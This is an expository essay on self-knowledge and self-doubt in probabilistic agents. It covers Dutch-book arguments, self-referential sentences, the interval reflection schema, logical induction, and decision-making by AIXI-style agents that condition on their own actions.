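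Many probability theorists think such doubts are irrational because they expose an agent to a sure loss. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, traces the usual argument to Soshichi Uchii in 1973. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.3, but she is only 90% sure of this. She should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if her credence in rain is 0.3. Since it is 0.3, she has to pay out the dollar and is bound to lose 10 cents. If she is instead wrongly certain that her credence is 0.5, she will pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar only if it is 0.5, and she will lose the dollar.

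Roush replies that the same reasoning would make it irrational to be unsure about a coin that has already landed under a cup. If the coin shows heads, anyone who bets on tails will lose, but only because they don't know how it landed. A loss is sure only if it occurs in every relevant possible world, and Ann could have had a different credence in rain. When we assess a bet on rain, we hold that credence fixed because it determines the price she accepts. When she bets on what her credence is, her price depends on her 90% confidence, so we should hold that confidence fixed instead. She then wins in some possible worlds.

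A more elaborate argument uses the principle Christensen criticised, that an agent's credence in A, conditional on its credence in A being x, should be x. The principle implies that an agent that is certain what its credence in A is must be right about it. So if violating the principle guaranteed a loss, rationality would require at least this much self-knowledge.

Suppose Ann is 90% sure that her credence in rain is 0.3 but has credence 0.5 in rain *given* that it is 0.3. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on rain for 50 cents, with a refund if her credence is not 0.3. If her credence is 0.3, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 30 cents. Ann also pays 9 cents for a ticket that pays 10 cents if her credence is 0.3. She loses 19 cents if her credence is 0.3 and 9 cents if it is not.

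Christensen blamed such losses on the bookmaker's better information. Roush argues that Ann can avoid them without satisfying the principle, as long as she has only one price for rain in each possible world. Her alternative, *No Gratuitous Interference*, makes the credence in A, given that one's credence in A is x, equal to whatever one's credence in A actually is. The idea is that merely having a belief is no reason to have it. (The rule applies only if the agent has no opinion about how its credence relates to the truth.)

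The two principles differ when an agent is wrong or unsure about itself. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.3, but she thinks that credence is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8. The principle that Christensen criticised would require her credence in rain to be the average, 0.55, which contradicts her actual 0.3. Under Roush's rule, her credence in rain is 0.3 whether she supposes that her credence is 0.3 or 0.8, so she faces no contradiction or sure loss.

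This is a good defence of the coherence of self-doubt, but it does not show that an agent can remain in doubt for long. Zollman and Dorst pointed out that an agent that reliably acts on its credences can discover them by watching what it does. If Ann sees herself refuse to pay 31 cents for a ticket on rain but buy one for 29, she knows roughly what her credence in rain is.

Roush's rule also does not cover an agent that has an opinion about its own reliability. Roush proposes that such an agent should match its credence to its believed reliability. Someone who is 95% confident that they saw John commit a murder, and then learns that such witnesses are right less than 95% of the time, should lower their confidence to the rate they now believe. In the earlier example with a possible fault, the probability of rain was about 0.56 given that the agent's later credence was 0.63, so this rule would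 also recommend 0.56.

The rule needs some doubt about one's present credences. If the agent is already certain that its credence is 0.63 and that such a credence deserves correction to 0.56, conditioning on these certainties changes nothing, and its credence stays at 0.63. A tiny doubt is not enough either. To have credence 0.63 in rain, and credence 0.56 given that its credence is 0.63, a coherent agent that is certain of its reliability must give a probability of at least 16% to having some other credence. (With dated credences, the agent can plan the correction before it knows which credence it will have.)

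Self-doubt can also be useful because it leads an agent to take precautions. Roush imagines an employer who may be biased against women without knowing it. If she is certain she is unbiased, she takes no precautions, but if she is unsure, she hides the applicants' names. The table shows the sum of Roush's illustrative payoffs for hiring well and for being right about oneself.

| | Certain she is unbiased | Unsure |
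|---|---|---|
| She is unbiased | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| She is biased | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

With these numbers, being unsure is better on average if there is more than a 1/3 chance that she is biased. It also avoids the worst outcome.

How much an agent should spend on precautions depends on the size of its doubt, not just on whether the doubt is above zero. If an undetected fault would cost the agent $5,000 and a check would certainly find it, a credence of 0.001 in a fault justifies paying up to $5 for the check, while an infinitesimal credence does not justify paying even a cent.

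## Does it help to know one's own probabilities only approximately?

An agent that keeps every credence strictly between 0 and 1 can't be certain of anything about itself. An agent could give up less by staying certain of its credences only to within a small range. If its credence in rain is 0.3, for example, it might be certain only that this credence lies between 0.29 and 0.31. Logicians developed this idea because exact self-knowledge is contradictory if an agent's language is rich enough, even at a single moment with no learning involved.

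### A sentence about its own probability

Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is less than 1/2", and suppose the agent always knows whether its probability for G is below 1/2. If it is, then G is true and the agent is certain of G, so its probability for G is 1. If it isn't, then the agent is certain that G is false, so its probability for G is 0. Both cases are contradictory, although we assumed only that the agent can answer one yes-or-no question about itself.

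Arithmetic is enough to construct G. We number all the sentences of the language, so that statements about sentences become statements about numbers. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, for any property the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. If the language has a symbol for the agent's own probabilities, "has probability below 1/2" is such a property, so G exists.

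Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, argues against forbidding the agent to form such sentences, because the usual ways of doing so also rule out harmless claims, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something", which generalises over all of Billy's beliefs. Self-reference can also happen by accident. In Campbell-Moore's example, a candidate called Smith says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today, not knowing that he will be the next Prime Minister.

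The agent in the four-world table at the start had complete introspective certainty without contradiction because no event in that table corresponds to G. Such an event would have to contain exactly the worlds in which the agent's credence in it is below 1/2. If it contained both worlds where the agent is in state q, the agent's credence in it there would be 1, so it should contain neither. If it contained neither, the credence would be 0, so it should contain both. It can't contain just one of them, because the agent has the same credence in both worlds. The contradiction doesn't arise in models built from sets of worlds because G is left out of them.

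### Certainty about intervals

As before, P is the agent's actual credence function, and p is the symbol the agent uses to describe its own credences. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a weaker form of self-knowledge in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < p(A) < b) = 1.

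This is the *interval self-knowledge schema*. Christiano and his co-authors, who developed it at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call it a reflection principle, but unlike van Fraassen's Reflection it concerns the agent's present credences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences.

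The schema also limits what the agent can think possible. If P(a ≤ p(A) ≤ b) is positive, then P(A) must lie between a and b, inclusive. If P(A) were below a or above b, the schema would make the agent certain of that, so P(a ≤ p(A) ≤ b) would be zero.

P must also be *coherent*, meaning that we can treat it as a probability distribution over worlds, where a world is now a complete and consistent set of sentences. The *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* lists three conditions as sufficient for this: tautologies have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(A) always equals P(A and B) + P(A and not B). We also need logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities. The agent is certain of the axioms of a background theory that includes arithmetic.

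The schema determines the agent's credence in G:

1. If P(G) were below 1/2, the schema would give P(p(G) < 1/2) = 1. This sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) would be 1.
2. If P(G) were above 1/2, the schema would give P(p(G) > 1/2) = 1, so P(G) would be 0.
3. Therefore P(G) = 1/2.

The agent is then certain that p(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and likewise for every narrower interval around 1/2 with rational endpoints. But it has credence 1/2 in G, and G is the claim that p(G) is below 1/2. So the agent gives probability 1/2 to p(G) being just below 1/2, and the same probability to its being exactly 1/2 or just above. It knows its credence to any accuracy we ask for, but not whether that credence is below 1/2.

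In the worlds where p(G) is below 1/2, it must be lower by an infinitesimal, because the agent has ruled out any ordinary difference, such as a millionth. Lewis and Skyrms had suggested infinitesimal credences, but here the credences are ordinary real numbers and the infinitesimals occur only in the worlds the agent believes in.

Let H be a second sentence, "my probability for H is less than 1". If P(H) were below 1, the agent would be certain of that, so it would be certain of H and P(H) would be 1. Therefore P(H) = 1, and H is false. So an agent that obeys the schema is certain of at least one falsehood about itself before it has learned anything. The error is infinitesimally small, since the agent is also certain that p(H) exceeds every rational number below 1.

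*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* accepts this to preserve consistency, but it affects what the agent believes about arithmetic. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses H to prove that a coherent function that obeys the schema gives probability zero to every set of standard theories of arithmetic, meaning theories that describe only the ordinary numbers. The agent is certain that 1 − p(H) is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. In any world where this is true, 1/(1 − p(H)) is larger than every ordinary whole number, so that world must contain additional whole numbers.

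Campbell-Moore makes a related criticism, that the construction badly violates the Gaifman condition. Under this condition, the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers up to n has it, as we would expect. In the construction, the agent is certain that p(H) is less than 1, so it is certain that p(H) is less than 1 − 1/n for some whole number n. But for each particular n, it is certain that p(H) is not less than 1 − 1/n.

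### Why a function that obeys the schema exists

Christiano and his co-authors prove that the schema is consistent. For each coherent function P, they define f(P) as the set of all coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every sentence of the form "a < p(A) < b" that is true of P. A function in f(P) may differ from P, but the schema requires P itself to belong to f(P), which would make P a fixed point of f.

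G alone shows why we should expect a fixed point. Every function in f(P) gives G probability 1 if P(G) is below 1/2, and probability 0 if P(G) is above 1/2. If P(G) is exactly 1/2, the functions in f(P) can give G any probability from 0 to 1, because no open interval around 1/2 settles which side of 1/2 p(G) is on. The graph is a horizontal line at 1, a vertical drop at 1/2, and a horizontal line at 0. The drop crosses the diagonal at 1/2, which is the fixed point. With exact self-knowledge, the vertical part would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

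For all sentences at once, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The coherent functions form a compact convex set, and f must meet three conditions:

- **Each f(P) is non-empty.** Take a world in which the symbol p has exactly the values of P, and let the new function give that world probability 1. (For this step, the axioms of the background theory must not mention p.)
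- **Each f(P) is convex.** If two functions are certain of the same sentences, so is any weighted average of them.
- **The graph of f is closed.** Suppose a sequence of functions Pₙ approaches P, and functions Qₙ in f(Pₙ) approach Q. If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(A) once n is large enough. From then on, Qₙ is certain of "a < p(A) < b", and therefore so is Q.

The inequalities are strict because of the third condition. If they used "≤" instead of "<", the limit could satisfy an inequality that no function in the sequence satisfies, and the argument would fail. The proof shows that a suitable function exists but gives no way to compute it.

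### What happens when the agent learns something

Suppose such an agent hears the wet forecast, which raises its credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.63. Its certainties persist, so it remains certain that its credence lies between 0.29 and 0.31. The table compares this undated description with dated ones, where p₀ and p₁ are the agent's credences before and after the forecast. The entries are for an agent that knew how it would respond to the forecast.

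| Claim | Credence before the forecast | Credence after a wet forecast | True afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 < p(rain) < 0.31 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.62 < p(rain) < 0.64 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0.29 < p₀(rain) < 0.31 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0.62 < p₁(rain) < 0.64 | 0.38 | 1 | yes |

In the first two rows, p means "my credence now". After the forecast, the agent is certain of something false about itself, and the error is no longer infinitesimal. If it then examines itself and sees a credence of about 0.63, it has to update on an event it gave probability zero. Knowing its credence only to within an interval doesn't help, because the old and new intervals do not overlap.

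The same thing happens whenever the agent learns something it wasn't already certain of. Learning E raises its credence in E from below 1 to 1. We can put the old and new credences in disjoint intervals with rational endpoints. The agent stays certain that its credence in E lies in the first interval, but the schema now requires it to be certain that the credence lies in the second, and a coherent credence function can't assign probability 1 to both. So conditioning preserves the schema only if the evidence already had probability 1, in which case conditioning leaves every credence unchanged.

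Wider intervals help only a little. If an agent were certain only that its credence in rain was between 0.2 and 0.7, it would still be right after a wet forecast, but a dry forecast would lower its credence to 0.097, which is outside the interval. An interval wide enough for every possible forecast gives very little information about the agent's present state.

If p instead names the old function, the first row is still true after the forecast, since it describes what the agent used to believe. But the agent then has no description of its new function and needs a second symbol for it. The last two rows show that this remedy, dating one's beliefs, works together with intervals.

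The fixed-point proof also works for dated beliefs. Fix the probabilities of the two forecasts at 0.38 and 0.62. Let f(P) now be the set of functions that give the forecasts these probabilities and have correct interval knowledge of P under the name p₀. Given each forecast, these functions must also have correct interval knowledge of P conditioned on that forecast, under the name p₁. The proof's three conditions hold for the same reasons as before, so some function obeys the schema for p₀ before the forecast and for p₁ after it.

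An agent without dates could instead be slightly less than certain of its interval, leaving some probability for others. As with regular credences, it could then learn its new interval by an ordinary update when it looked at itself. But the initial doubt is hard to justify, because the agent's credence before the forecast really was 0.3, and it doubted this only so that it could change its mind later. With dates, the agent can stay certain of its earlier interval and still learn the new one.

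### An agent that cannot believe that it obeys the schema

Let K be the sentence "p is coherent, and p obeys the interval self-knowledge schema", written in the agent's own language. (Here coherence includes being certain of everything the background theory proves.) If P is coherent and obeys the schema, K is true of the agent. But the agent must give K probability zero. The proof uses H, the sentence "my probability for H is less than 1":

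1. P obeys the schema, so P(H) = 1, as we saw above.
2. Take any world in which K is true, and suppose that p(H) is less than 1 there. K says that p obeys the schema, so in that world p gives probability 1 to the sentence "p(H) < 1".
3. The background theory proves that this sentence is equivalent to H. K says that p is coherent, so p(H) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
4. So p(H) = 1 in every world where K is true, which makes H false there.
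5. The probability of not-H is therefore at least P(K). But not-H has probability 0, so P(K) = 0.

An agent can therefore obey the schema, but it can't assign positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and does so. Researchers had hoped to build an agent that assigned a small positive probability to its own reflectiveness and became better at reasoning about itself by repeatedly conditioning on that reflectiveness. The proof rules this out because the first update would require dividing zero by zero.

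Approximating K by events of positive probability doesn't help either. Two worlds count as close if they agree on many sentences, so the worlds where K is true form a neighbourhood of each K-world. That neighbourhood has probability zero, so K lies outside the support of P, where choosing a quantity or a metric gives no answer.

The agent could have a primitive conditional probability given K, because K is consistent. K is true in a world with ordinary arithmetic where the symbol p has the values of P. But if the agent learned K and gave it probability 1, the agent would no longer obey the schema, because no coherent function that obeys the schema gives K positive probability. Like Moore's sentence, "It is raining and you do not believe it", K would have been true until the agent came to believe it.

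The difficulty is specific to an agent's beliefs about itself. An engineer can consistently be certain that the agent is coherent and obeys the schema, since the engineer would be using p for someone else's credences. The agent can also be certain of a good deal about itself one sentence at a time. For any particular A, a and b, and any small positive ε, it gives probability 1 to this claim:

if a < p(A) < b, then p(a − ε < p(A) < b + ε) > 1 − ε.

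Suppose the agent were not certain of this weaker principle for some sentence A. It would then give positive probability to p(A) lying between a and b, so P(A) would have to lie in that interval, endpoints included. By the schema, the agent would be certain that p(A) lies in the slightly wider interval and, applying the schema again, certain that its credence in this exceeds 1 − ε, which contradicts the assumption. This argument covers only one sentence at a time. The people who discussed the weaker principle suspected that the agent still could not be certain of it for all sentences at once if ε is small.

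### Self-knowledge as an axiom

The difference between obeying a principle and being certain of it also explains some results about *type-free* probability, which can apply to sentences that mention probability. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) set out a basic type-free system with the usual rules for finite sums of probabilities and a rule called Necessitation, by which anything the system proves has probability 1. They then test which principles of self-knowledge one can add as axioms.

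One of these is Luminosity, in the form "if A has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that A has probability 1". This is introspective certainty restricted to the agent's certainties, and it leads to a contradiction. H says that H does not have probability 1, so if H has probability 1, then H is false. The system proves this conditional, so by Necessitation the conditional has probability 1. Suppose that H has probability 1. By Luminosity, it has probability 1 that H has probability 1, so not-H also has probability 1, which is impossible. H therefore does not have probability 1, which is what H says. This proves H, so by Necessitation H has probability 1, a contradiction.

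Cieśliński and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a probability function that satisfies Luminosity. The last step applies Necessitation to a result proved from Luminosity. That is allowed only if Luminosity is an axiom, and the system gives its axioms probability 1. They also show that one can't add the principle that if the agent is not certain of A, then it is certain that it is not certain of A. But one can add the converse of Luminosity, which says that if the agent is certain that it is certain of A, then it is certain of A. The interval schema also implies this converse, since an agent that obeys the schema gives "p(A) = 1" probability 0 unless P(A) = 1.

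They think these results fit Timothy Williamson's view, which he defends on other grounds, that we are not always in a position to know our own states of mind. I am more cautious about that inference than about the proofs, because the contradictions come from sentences like H and so don't show that anyone is ever unsure about their credence in rain.

The results also affect regular agents, which give probability 1 only to necessary truths. If regularity is an axiom, whatever has probability 1 is true. Cieśliński and colleagues note that this is inconsistent with Necessitation, as H again shows. If H had probability 1, it would be true, and so would not have probability 1. Therefore H does not have probability 1. This proves H, so by Necessitation H has probability 1.

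Campbell-Moore keeps introspection by changing how we state it. Her semantics adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which evaluates sentences in stages and never labels some of them true or false, such as "this sentence is not true". In her version of introspection, if the sentence "A has probability at least x" is *true*, then that sentence has probability 1. Claims about the probability of rain are labeled true in the ordinary way, so the agent knows its credence in rain. Claims about the probability of G may never be labeled true, in which case the principle doesn't apply to them.

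In return, some sentences have only a range of probabilities. For a sentence like G, that range may be the whole interval from 0 to 1. The agent may also be uncertain of "A or not A" when A is paradoxical, so it doesn't obey all the usual laws of probability. But the semantics can satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition, which the construction by Christiano and his co-authors cannot.

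Knowing one's own probabilities only approximately doesn't help with learning. An agent that is certain its own probability of rain is at least 0.3 will stay certain of this after a dry forecast, unless the claim specifies the time it applies to.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a reasoner that combines dates, intervals and confidence short of certainty. They designed it for uncertainty about mathematics, where calculation alone can change credences. Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences while a slow theorem prover supplies it with proofs.

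We can think of the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. On day n, Pₙ(A) is the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence A is true. A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling these tickets that a computer can work out in polynomial time. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. Each day, it searches for prices at which a combination of many traders can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences are true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because each trader's trades must vary continuously with the prices. Unlike the function in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, these prices are computable.

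Let pₙ be the reasoner's name for its prices on day n. Its self-knowledge concerns a sequence of sentences A₁, A₂ and so on, with a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ for each day. For any margins δₙ that shrink to zero (and are easy to compute), there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that on every day n:

- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies between the bounds by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(aₙ < pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ) is greater than 1 − εₙ;
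- if Pₙ(Aₙ) lies outside the bounds by at least δₙ, then Pₙ(aₙ < pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ) is less than εₙ.

So the reasoner becomes nearly certain that true interval claims about its current prices are true and that false ones are false. Suppose its price for rain is 0.3 on day 10 and 0.63 on day 11. The claim that p₁₀(rain) lies between 0.29 and 0.31 is still true on day 11, and the reasoner can go on believing it.

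The dated version of G is the sentence "on day n, my price for this sentence is below 1/2". The price of such a sentence on day n approaches 1/2 as n grows. If it were noticeably lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if it were noticeably higher, the sentence would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner asking how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. Your confidence should settle so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%. Once day n has passed, the reasoner can compute the old price and become confident of the answer.

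A logical inductor also trusts its later prices. Its current price for a sentence is approximately the price it expects to have on any given later day, which is the averaging condition from the discussion of Reflection. The self-trust theorem adds, roughly, that

Pₙ(A and my later price for A exceeds x) ≥ x × Pₙ(my later price for A exceeds x),

up to an error that vanishes as n grows. If we divide by the probability on the right, this says that given a later price above 0.95, the present probability should be at least 0.95. "Exceeds x" is a matter of degree here. It counts for nothing when the later price is x or less, and rises gradually to full weight as the price climbs a little above x. Without this, the theorem would be false for sentences such as "my later price for this sentence is below 1/2", since a later price of exactly 1/2 makes that sentence false.

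Writing the theorem as a product avoids division by zero, but the theorem then provides no guidance about later states the reasoner has ruled out, because both sides are zero when the probability on the right is zero. If that probability shrinks towards zero faster than the error does, the inequality again places no useful limit on the conditional probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probabilities for logical inductors with the ratio formula, but cap the result at 1 because on an early day the price of "A and B" might be 0.12 while the price of B is only 0.01. When B has price zero, they set the probability of every sentence given B to 1, even for contradictions. They call this choice nonstandard but convenient. B is then like the conditions in Popper's system that make every proposition certain, and the agent has no usable beliefs conditional on B that day.

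"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's prices given B, taken on every day, form a logical inductor for the original theory with B added as an axiom. This new inductor's self-knowledge is about its own prices, which are the conditional ones. The old prices and the conditional prices come from different computations and have different names, so the conditioned reasoner can know both. In the interval schema, the single symbol p had to stand for both the old and the conditional probabilities.

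A logical inductor can also recover from a price of zero, because it doesn't compute each day's prices by conditioning the previous day's. If we set all its prices to zero on day 23, the sequence is still a logical inductor, and later prices will eventually correct the mistake. For any sentence that the theory doesn't refute, the limiting price must be above zero. Otherwise a trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on a ticket for the sentence once the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another once it falls below 1/4, and so on, accumulating an unlimited number of tickets on a sentence that might be true.

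In the same example, the reasoner can be completely wrong about itself on day 23 without violating any of the theorems. The theorems cover sequences of sentences in the long run, and they put no computable limit on how long the run must be. So an agent that looks at itself once and finds an unexpected credence can't rely on them. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm is not for practical use, and compare it to other ideal methods that have helped researchers design usable ones.

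A logical inductor also learns its own probabilities by calculation, not by observing the machine it runs on. Suppose the algorithm gives rain a probability of 0.3 on day 10, but a hardware fault makes the machine store 0.9. The sentence "p₁₀(rain) = 0.9" is then a false statement of arithmetic that the theory refutes, so its probability tends to zero, and conditioning on it is like adding a contradiction to the axioms. To learn about the fault, the reasoner needs a separate sentence about the hardware, such as "the machine stored 0.9 on day 10". If the theory neither proves nor refutes that sentence, its probability stays above zero in the limit, and the reasoner can condition on it.

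## What happens when an agent conditions on an action it was certain not to take?

An agent's self-model can predict its actions as well as its beliefs. Null events then matter even if nothing surprising ever happens, because the agent may need probabilities conditional on actions it will never take. Many agents choose between two actions by computing the expected payoff given each one and taking the action with the higher payoff. If such an agent is certain that it will not take one of the actions, the ratio formula leaves the expected payoff for that action undefined.

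### A belief that keeps itself true

Suppose an agent can stay at home, which it knows pays 5, or go to a market, which would in fact pay 10. It is certain that it will stay. To calculate its expected payoff from going, it has to take each possible payoff and divide the probability that it goes and gets that payoff by the probability that it goes. Each division is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent could assign any number to the expected payoff.

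| Payoff the agent expects from going | What it does | Its prediction that it will stay | What it learns about the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | stays | true | nothing |
| 10 | goes | false | the market pays 10 |

If the agent fills the gap with 2, it stays at home and its prediction comes true. It can repeat this choice a thousand times, losing 5 each time, without observing anything that contradicts its beliefs. If it fills the gap with 10, it goes to the market and must update on an event it gave probability zero.

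An agent that understands its own decision rule is more limited in what it can expect from going to the market. If it is certain that it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and certain that it will stay, then it can't expect more from going than the 5 it expects from staying. So every estimate that fits its beliefs about itself is too low. Primitive conditional probabilities would give it a definite estimate, but that would also have to be 5 or less.

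Giving the excluded action a small positive probability doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.001 to going, but thinks it would go only if a fault had damaged its judgment, and that it would then get lost and earn nothing. The ratio formula now works, but it yields an expected payoff of 0 for going, so the agent still stays. The agent has correctly inferred what going would indicate about itself, but it still hasn't learned what it needed to know about the market.

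### Hoang's impossibility theorem

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) divides an agent, Alice, into an epistemic system called Emma, which forms beliefs, and a decision system called Dan, which decides. Emma uses only the laws of probability. She *counterfactually prefers* an action if she expects at least as much reward given that action as given any other. If Emma is certain what Dan will do, she can't make this comparison.

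Hoang therefore assumes that Emma has *imperfect knowledge* of Dan, meaning that she gives every option positive probability. This is reasonable for real systems because even if Emma has just inspected Dan and knows his data, he could change slightly before he runs his computation.

Imperfect knowledge makes all the expected rewards well defined, but Hoang proves that it doesn't guarantee good choices. Dan must choose one of n closed boxes. A predictor, Omega, has the same data as Emma and knows her prior, so it can compute her credence that Dan will choose each box. Emma is certain of all this. Omega puts a reward of 1 in the first box that Emma thinks Dan will choose with probability at most 1/n, and leaves the others empty. At least one box qualifies because her n credences add up to 1.

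With two boxes, if Emma gives box 1 probability 0.7, the reward is in box 2, which she thinks Dan will choose with probability 0.3. If she gives box 1 probability 0.2, the reward is in box 1. Emma can work out where the reward is, so she prefers that box, but she never thinks Dan will choose it with probability more than 1/2. With n boxes, she gives probability at least 1 − 1/n to Dan making a choice she considers bad. The result is almost the same if she is only nearly certain about Omega.

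Hoang concludes that no decision algorithm can guarantee the counterfactually best choice. I think this is slightly too strong, because the theorem only limits what Emma can expect. Dan still gets the reward if, for example, she gives box 2 probability 0.3 and he chooses it. But Emma can't be certain that Dan always finds the full box, because she would then give that box probability 1, and Omega would have put the reward elsewhere.

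The theorem does not apply to AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers all environments that a computer program could simulate (in a suitably broad sense), gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Hoang points out that the reward for an action in this framework can't depend on how likely AIXI thought it was to take that action. Omega's rule therefore can't be part of any environment AIXI considers.

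AIXI also avoids the problem of excluded actions. Each of its environments takes an action as input and returns probabilities for what AIXI will observe, so these probabilities are defined even for actions that AIXI will never take. But this works only because AIXI treats itself as outside the world. Hoang considers that unrealistic, since other parts of the world can study a real agent and respond to what they find.

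### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) gives AIXI a self-model. The resulting agent, Self-AIXI, has one weighted mixture of possible environments and another of possible *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each action after each history. It updates the environment weights when it observes something and the policy weights when it acts.

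Self-AIXI uses its self-model to avoid planning far ahead. It computes the reward it expects from taking each available action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the best action, and its self-model learns from this choice. As the self-model comes to predict these small improvements, looking one step ahead has the effect of looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. In experiments with practical approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

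Excluded actions cause less trouble for Self-AIXI than for the agent that stayed at home, because Self-AIXI's environments still take actions as inputs. It can therefore predict the immediate result of any action. But if its self-model gives an action probability zero, conditioning on that action makes every policy's weight 0/0. The agent then can't predict what it would do next, and it needs this prediction to value the action.

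Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under two main assumptions. The mixture of policies must include Self-AIXI's own policy. The agent must also be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that the performance gap between its self-model and the best plan is not much larger after an arbitrary action than after the actions it usually takes.

They conjectured that the second assumption holds except in some exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) disproves this by constructing an environment in which Self-AIXI, with the kind of simplicity-based prior that AIXI uses, never learns to act optimally by its own standards. The construction requires choosing a suitable programming language, because the language determines which hypotheses count as simple.

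### One mixture for actions and observations

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a more direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses one mixture of programs to predict its actions and observations as a single sequence. When it considers an action, it reweights the programs by how well they predicted that action, as well as its past actions and observations.

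This mixture gives every finite sequence positive probability, so joint AIXI never divides by zero. But it can fail to learn a very simple environment. Suppose each action is 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit as a reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will copy the action. The total probability it gives to the observed rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's mixture gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, so the total probability AIXI gives to those rewards stays above that weight.

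No computer program can produce these troublesome action sequences. Wyeth and Hutter allow them because joint AIXI's own policy is harder to compute than any of the programs in its mixture. They could not find a useful guarantee about the actions it would choose, so they assumed the worst case. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1. A small change, rescaling them to add up to 1 at each step, removes part of the problem. The agent then learns every deterministic environment in its class, whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether this extends to environments with random outcomes.

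### Updating on one's own action

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also use one mixture, in which each hypothesis is a whole universe U. Let h be the history so far, w(U | h) the weight of U after that history, and Σ a sum over all universes. When the agent takes action a and then observes e, it goes through four steps:

1. It predicts its action: P(a | h) = Σ w(U | h) × U(a | h).
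2. It updates on the action: w(U | h, a) = w(U | h) × U(a | h) / P(a | h).
3. It predicts its observation: P(e | h, a) = Σ w(U | h, a) × U(e | h, a).
4. It updates on the observation: w(U | h, a, e) = w(U | h, a) × U(e | h, a) / P(e | h, a).

AIXI has no equivalent of step 2, which treats the agent's action as evidence about the universe it is in. To compare actions, the agent works through steps 2 and 3 hypothetically for each one.

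Suppose it plays a prisoner's dilemma against an agent that may be a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent believes that they will probably act alike:

| Universe | Weight | Weight if the agent cooperates | Weight if the agent defects | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 |
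| both defect | 0.45 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| only the agent cooperates | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| only the other cooperates | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 |

The agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates.

The agent can instead treat the action as an *intervention*, leaving the weights as they were before the action. The other player then cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, so the agent defects. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* conditions on actions rather than intervening on them, partly because this makes new ways of reaching cooperation possible and partly because current AI models that predict text estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions.

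Even a weak link between an action and the rest of the world can change which action is best. In Hoang's version of Newcomb's paradox, Alice can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing, say, $1,000. Omega estimates the probability that she will take only the closed box, and puts $1,000,000 in it with that probability. Taking only the closed box is better if Alice expects Omega's estimate to be more than 0.001 higher given that she does so than given that she takes both. If Omega knows no more about Alice than she does, its estimate is the same either way, and she should take both.

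### Actions and histories with probability zero

If every universe with positive weight has the agent cooperating, then P(defect | h) = 0 and the second step divides zero by zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires the mixture to have a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning every finite history, and every action after it, has positive probability. Including a single universe that produces actions and observations completely at random is enough.

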